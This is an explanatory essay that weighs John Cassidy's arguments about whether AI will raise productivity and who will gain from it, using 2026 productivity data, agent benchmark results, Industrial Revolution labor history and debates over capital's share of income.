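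Cassidy did some of this checking himself. He told readers how the researchers defined success, noted that the report was more nuanced than much of the news coverage, and sent messages to the Media Lab and two authors, who did not answer. He also passed on a news report that the lab was quietly restricting access to the study. But he also shifted from organizations to pilots without comment, and asked why more companies were not seeing gains, as if the study had shown that they weren't.

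Cassidy also cited a survey by the consulting firm Akkodis, which found that the share of chief executives who were "very confident" in their AI strategy had fallen from 82 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2025. The drop is weak evidence that AI does not work, since executives may also lose confidence when competitors seem to be using it better. In his May 2026 column, Cassidy cited surveys from the consulting firm McKinsey and the software company Dataiku. All three firms sell help with technology, so they have a commercial interest in finding that other companies need it.

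### Why workers can gain when companies do not

Cassidy also reports controlled trials, which are the best evidence against the gloomy reading. In 2023 two MIT economists ran a randomized experiment in which people with access to ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks faster and produced better work. Other teams found gains among programmers and customer-support agents. Random assignment makes the MIT result much better evidence that AI caused the improvement than an executive's recollection would be. But the trial covered only a few tasks, and a company's profit depends on many others.

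A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still have to wait a week for the client's signature. Employees may also keep the saved time for themselves. The Media Lab researchers found many workers using their own chatbot accounts at work, and reported that this "shadow AI economy" often gave a better return than employers' official projects. If so, a survey of official projects misses some of the benefit.

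Cassidy's historical explanation is that AI may be a general-purpose technology, one that can be used across most of the economy once skills and equipment have adapted to it. James Watt's steam engine dates from 1769, but 30 years later most British cotton factories still ran on water wheels, partly because coal was hard to transport before steam railways. AI reaches workers through computers and networks that their employers already own, so it does not have to wait for anything quite like railways. That may be why nearly half of workers were using it within three years of ChatGPT's release. Reorganizing the work is more likely to be the slow part.

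Reorganization can lower productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the J curve. A company might have 100 workers who make 100 units a day. If it moves ten of them to setting up an AI system, the other 90 make 90 units. The company still pays for 100 workers' hours, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten are building something useful. If the system later allows all 100 to make 120 units a day, productivity ends up 20 percent above where it began.

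In a paper using firm-level data collected with the Census Bureau, Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and three other economists reported that American manufacturers might be in the downward part of such a curve. "AI isn't plug and play," McElheran wrote. Cassidy points out that this theory is ultimately optimistic for business. It is also easy to abuse, because disappointing results fit both a good technology in its early years and a bad one that will never pay off. To tell the two apart, economists have to follow the same firms long enough to see whether early adopters recover.

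### Productivity in 2026

On November 5, 2026, the government announced that nonfarm business productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8 percent (24/7 Wall St., *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026). At a sustained 3.6 percent a year, output per hour would double in about 20 years.

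One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, however. Over the full year productivity rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The estimates also change. Newsroom America reported second-quarter growth of 1.4 percent in August, but by November the estimate had risen to 2.1 percent. Productivity growth in manufacturing moved in the opposite direction from the rest of the economy, falling from 1.9 percent in the second quarter to 0.3 percent in the third. A reader could cite the third quarter to confirm McElheran's J curve or the second to reject it.

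A comparison over a longer period is more encouraging. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, puts productivity growth at about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent since 2022. The table compares these rates with Cassidy's and shows how long productivity would take to double at each, calculated with exact compounding.

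| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Years to double | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–1996 | 1.5% | 47 | The New Yorker |
| 1996–2000 | 2.75% | 26 | The New Yorker |
| 2001–2004 | 3.5% | 20 | The New Yorker |
| 2005–2012 | 1.5% | 47 | The New Yorker |
| 2013–2019 | 1.3% | 54 | CSIS |
| Since 2022 | 2.4% | 29 | CSIS |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

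Productivity growth since 2022 is closer to the rate of the late 1990s than to that of the slow years Cassidy described in 2013. But CSIS considers the data too thin to credit AI, and rough arithmetic supports that caution. Four years of growth at 2.4 percent instead of 1.3 percent leave output per hour about 4.4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If the 45.6 percent of workers who used AI in mid-2025 each saved one hour in a 40-hour week and spent it on equally useful work, output per hour would rise by a little over 1 percent, about a quarter of the improvement. AI would have to save those workers about four hours a week to explain all of it.

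The timing also weakens the optimists' case. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the latest year, slightly below the average since 2022, even though AI improved a great deal in that year. If AI were already driving the national figures, growth should have picked up. The strong third quarter may be the start of a pickup, but it would take several more like it to confirm one.

### Whether Cassidy underrates AI

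No critic seems to have accused Cassidy by name of underrating AI. The responses that name him, such as Vernengo's and the blog post *Antisocial Media* (2013), concern his older articles on productivity. The charge still deserves an answer, because his 2025 column relied heavily on what AI could not yet do. One executive quoted in it complained that AI "repeats the same mistakes" and does not remember clients' preferences. Cassidy suggested that for many established businesses generative AI, "at least in its current incarnation," might not be as good as its reputation.

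Given that qualification, Cassidy did not claim that AI would stay as it was. But his comparisons with steam and electricity are mostly about how slowly people adopt an invention, and they barely allow for the invention itself changing within months. He also listed industries that seemed unlikely to be transformed soon, including retail, construction and care work, which together employ about 50 million Americans, roughly a third of the country's workers. Even if he was right about all of them, most of the workforce was still exposed.

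Gordon's old objections to computers also apply less well to AI. He doubted smartphones because they did not replace human labor, and he doubted faster computers because the people using them could not think or type any faster. An AI agent that completes a project by itself replaces labor and is not limited by how fast a person can think or type.

The Remote Labor Index tests this ability fairly directly by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

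A hypothetical example shows why such a change could suddenly matter to a business. A freelancer charges $1,000 for a project. An AI attempt costs $50, and checking it costs $200. If the attempt fails, the company hires the freelancer anyway. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying AI first raises the average cost to $1,225. At 21 percent, the average cost is $1,040, still slightly more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 percent, it falls to $837, a saving of about 16 percent. The company breaks even at a success rate of 25 percent, so agents could improve for years before using them saved any money. An executive who saw no profit from the tools of 2025 may therefore have been right about them but had little basis for predicting the results in 2027.

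In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. It is still a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to spread as slowly as the steam engine did, because a business that spends two years reorganizing around today's models may find much better ones available when it finishes.

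Neither result measures profits or national output. Well-specified tasks leave out much of what the executives complained about, such as knowing a client's history or deciding which task is worth doing. The $163 saved on the freelance project may lower customers' prices instead of raising profits. Labor productivity would rise in either case, because the same project would take fewer hours of human work, but national output would rise only if the freelancer found other useful work.

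## The history of labor as evidence about who gains from AI

Cassidy's second doubt is about people like the freelancer who loses a project to an AI agent. Supposing that AI will transform the economy, he asks who will receive the gains.

Cassidy looked to the Industrial Revolution for evidence about who gains from AI in "How to Survive the A.I. Revolution," an April 2025 New Yorker essay printed as "Luddite Lessons," and in *Capitalism and Its Critics*, published the next month. In an interview with Lynn Parramore, *What’s Next for Capitalism*, he said that economists had seemed more pessimistic when he was reporting for the magazine early that year. A few years before, most had expected AI to raise productivity and wages after some disruption. Now some prominent ones were considering that it might replace workers instead of helping them.

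### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

The Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers in northern England who used hand tools. Cassidy told EconoFact in April 2026 that old laws, some Elizabethan, had protected these trades by requiring apprenticeships and banning some cheap imports. Water-powered and later steam-powered machines then did the same work for less, while the authorities let the protections lapse. The workers started breaking machines only after they had petitioned Parliament, where most northern towns had no members, and been ignored.

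Cassidy thinks the Luddites understood their situation well and acted rationally, and he titled his chapter on them "The Logic of the Luddites." "Luddite" was an insult even in the part of England where he grew up. Michael Klein, EconoFact's executive editor, told Cassidy that the chapter changed his view of its subjects more than any other chapter did.

The pay figures support Cassidy. Handloom workers in the English cotton industry averaged 240 pence a week in 1806 but less than 100 pence by 1820, according to Knowable Magazine. Their real wages eventually fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade anyway because power looms created relatively few factory jobs for them to move to.

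Machines were only one cause. Power looms were still uncommon during the main Luddite attacks of 1811 to 1816, and many soldiers came home looking for work when the Napoleonic Wars ended. Weavers had also benefited earlier from mechanical spinning, which made yarn cheap and plentiful and so increased the demand for weavers, until the power loom took over weaving too.

The economist David Ricardo first thought that machinery would help workers, then changed his mind, probably because of what had happened in textiles. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, conclude that automation can raise wages, but only when it comes with other changes, such as new tasks in which workers are more productive.

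Such changes came slowly. Historians call roughly the first 50 years of British industrialization "Engels' Pause", a period when wages lagged behind productivity. In an earlier interview, EconoFact's *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025), Cassidy says historians still disagree about whether wages rose a little or not at all. Fifty years is longer than most working lives, so many of the people hurt by industrialization never saw its gains.

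Karl Marx, writing near the end of this period, expected a "reserve army" of the unemployed to keep wages low and make workers' lives steadily worse. Cassidy thinks Marx had some evidence for this but was wrong about what would follow. Wages later rose as demand for labor grew and workers formed unions. Britain passed Factory Acts to limit the worst conditions, and Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany to keep workers from turning to socialism.

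Cassidy admits that optimists can take some comfort from this history. In WNYC's *300 Years of Critiquing Capitalism*, he says that capitalism has created more jobs than it has destroyed over the very long term, though this did not help the Luddites.

The interviewers who praised the book said little about its treatment of technology apart from the Luddites. In *John Cassidy*, his introduction to a Yale Review interview, Surowiecki admires how the book shows capitalism adapting to survive. But he also suggested to Cassidy that American workers had done reasonably well over the past decade, with real wage growth and a small decline in inequality. Cassidy agreed about wages since 2015, but replied that they had grown very little since the early 1970s compared with the decades before.

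### Abundance and the owners of capital

In January 2026 Cassidy turned from the weavers to Silicon Valley's promises. *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance* begins with Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who predicted in 2024 that AI would bring "an era of abundance." Elon Musk later put "sustainable abundance" into Tesla's mission statement, then changed it to "amazing abundance" because that sounded more joyful. Cassidy points out that Marx used the idea in 1875, when he wrote that society could fully leave capitalism behind only when cooperative wealth flowed "more abundantly." Marx assumed that the wealth would be held in common, whereas private investors own the AI companies.

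Two weeks before the column appeared, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) why ownership could matter so much. Capital, meaning buildings, tools and machines, has so far needed workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each one earns less and the people who can swing them earn more. Trammell and Patel think this has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 percent.

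The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap capital for labor when their relative prices change. When capital per worker rises, owners' income falls relative to workers' if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one. Suppose capital per worker rises by 10 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on each unit of capital falls by roughly 20 percent relative to wages. Even with 10 percent more capital, owners' total income falls by roughly 10 percent relative to workers'. If the elasticity is 2, the return falls by only about 5 percent, and owners' income rises by about 5 percent relative to workers'.

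An invented example shows what would happen if machines could replace workers completely. Ten people produce $1,000 worth of goods a day. They earn $60 each, or $600 in total, and the owners of their equipment get $400. Better equipment then doubles what each person can produce. If workers still get 60 percent of the total, their pay rises to $120 each.

If a robot could do a person's whole job and rented for $30 a day, no employer would pay a person more than that. With 90 robots working beside the ten workers, output would reach $10,000 a day, ten times what it was. The workers would earn $300 between them, or 3 percent of it, even though none had lost a job. The owners would get the other $9,700. Prices would have to fall by half for the workers to buy as much as before.

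They would do much better if they owned some of the robots. If a public fund held a fifth of the capital and shared its income equally, each person would receive another $194 a day. Cassidy has mentioned such a fund, a universal basic income and heavier taxes on capital as possible responses. He told EconoFact that a democracy would not let most income go to the owners of capital indefinitely.

In the same interview he said that there had already been a big shift "from capital to labor" over 20 years, from 65 percent of GDP to below 50. He evidently meant that labor's share had fallen. Even then, his figures are hard to reconcile with Trammell and Patel's range, which leaves labor with at least 60 percent.

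Trammell and Patel also favor a highly progressive tax on capital but expect it to be difficult to collect. If one of two countries raises its tax, investors can send all their new money to the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. At 100 percent, which they think possible in a fully automated economy, this would take a year or less. They conclude that governments would have to cooperate on the tax. Cassidy has also suggested that a global wealth tax might become essential.

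In an interview for The UnPopulist, *How the Right and the Left Converged Against Capitalism*, Cassidy also asks who will buy what the robots make if workers have no money. The British economist John Hobson raised a similar problem, underconsumption, in the late 19th century, and Cassidy says the idea eventually gave rise to Keynesian economics. The robots' owners would receive enough income to buy everything, but demand would fall short if they tried to save more than businesses wanted to invest. Building more robots could absorb those savings for a long time, but it would also increase the owners' share of income.

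### Whether people will find other work

Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most economists who have measured the elasticity of substitution put it well below one. Trammell and Patel accept this about the past. But the estimates are based on machines that needed people to work with them, so they can't settle what would happen with machines that don't.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a different objection, reported in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He notes that after machines eliminated most farm work, people created new kinds of valuable work. He also finds it contradictory to assume that AI will do everything while property laws stay the same.

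Farm workers moved into factories and offices, where tractors could not do their jobs. Cassidy made a similar point when Parramore raised the historical objection. He agreed that factory jobs had replaced many of the lost artisans' jobs and that service jobs had later replaced many factory jobs. But services now make up about 80 percent of the American economy, and AI seems to be aimed mainly at them.

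The central disagreement is whether some important kind of work will continue to need people. Trammell and Patel concede that if it does, demand for labor could soar and labor's share of income could even rise. Cassidy suggests that care work, electrical work and car repair might still need people, because robots have advanced more slowly than software. That would protect people already in those trades, at least for a while. It might do less for a displaced accountant, especially if thousands of others also retrain as electricians and push down the pay.

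The consulting firm McKinsey expects this sort of difficulty even in a hopeful forecast. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, say that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupations, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

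### Pro-worker AI

Cassidy considered a more direct remedy in March 2026, after new AI tools frightened investors. RealClearBooks' *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) reproduces the opening of his column, which describes how shares fell in software companies such as Salesforce and Workday, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, and wealth managers including Charles Schwab. The selling spread after Citrini Research, a little-known firm, published a "thought exercise" in which white-collar unemployment caused a recession.

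Cassidy contrasted the investors, who assumed that AI would develop in one direction whatever anyone did, with three MIT economists who think the direction is a choice. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) propose that governments encourage pro-worker AI, which makes people more capable instead of replacing them. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, illustrates the difference with two older technologies. Automatic switching replaced telephone operators, but the Internet made the blogger better at his job because he could look up articles from his desk and so checked many more of them.

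The three economists are especially critical of "so-so automation," which replaces workers without doing the job much better. *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?* (Presley, 2026) gives the example of frustrating customer-service bots. In a hypothetical case, a human agent costs $5 a call and a bot costs $4.50. Using the bot saves the company 50 cents, and the agent loses $5 of work. If the bot cost 50 cents, the company would save $4.50, which it or its customers could spend on other things that people make. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers as a whole than excellent automation, at least while excellent machines leave them other jobs to do.

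A company has little reason to count the agent's lost income when it chooses the bot. Cassidy's account of externalities in *How Markets Fail* suggests a case for government action here, much as it did for the sparks from Pigou's steam train, but deciding what to do is harder. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the free-market institute AEI, replies that technology's effects on jobs are messy and depend on millions of business decisions that Washington cannot plan. It draws on the economist Joshua Gans, who thinks the pro-worker AI proposal contradicts itself.

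Instead of planning every decision, a government could, for example, tax wages less heavily relative to machines and leave companies to choose. But such a policy could not reliably separate good uses of AI from bad, since the same model can help a lawyer draft a contract or replace the lawyer. Cassidy's history also supports this proposal less than it supports redistribution. The unions, Factory Acts and social insurance that he credits with improving workers' lives mostly changed how employers treated people and who received the income, and had much less effect on which machines engineers invented.

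### White-collar jobs in 2026

Cassidy told EconoFact in April 2026 that he doubted AI would cause "massive, massive job displacement" but was certain it would cause a significant amount. In November, a report gave a rough idea of the scale. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. That gap equals about 1 percent of American workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

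The report offers AI only as a possible cause. ChatGPT was less than six months old in April 2023, too new to explain the start of the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. The estimate also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their old rate.

Evidence about young workers points more clearly to AI. Stanford economists found in payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent in just over a year, according to Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026). *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates with the most exposed majors initially had employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. They earned less partly because they took jobs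 in lower-paying sectors. Palmer's *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (2026) compares the job market for computer science graduates to that of a major recession.

A general slump would hurt graduates in every subject, so it would not explain why those with majors exposed to AI did worse. A slump confined to the technology industry might explain it, because many of those graduates would have gone to work there. If AI is the main cause, the losses should spread to exposed jobs in industries that never had a pandemic hiring boom.

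Slower hiring also hurts different people than the power loom did. The weavers were already in the trade when their pay collapsed. Today's experienced accountants and programmers may keep their jobs and salaries while their employers stop hiring beginners, so average pay could look healthy for years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives a more hopeful explanation for the lack of mass layoffs, which is that AI may take over many tasks but perhaps not whole jobs. A company that needs fewer hours of work can still reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave.

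These figures cover jobs and starting pay, which are only part of Cassidy's question. A country could lose 1.5 million office jobs while its workers still received most of AI's gains through higher wages elsewhere. It could also lose no office jobs while workers received very little, as in the example of the ten workers and 90 robots. To find out who gains, economists would have to compare pay with productivity across the whole workforce for several years, as historians did to identify Engels' Pause.
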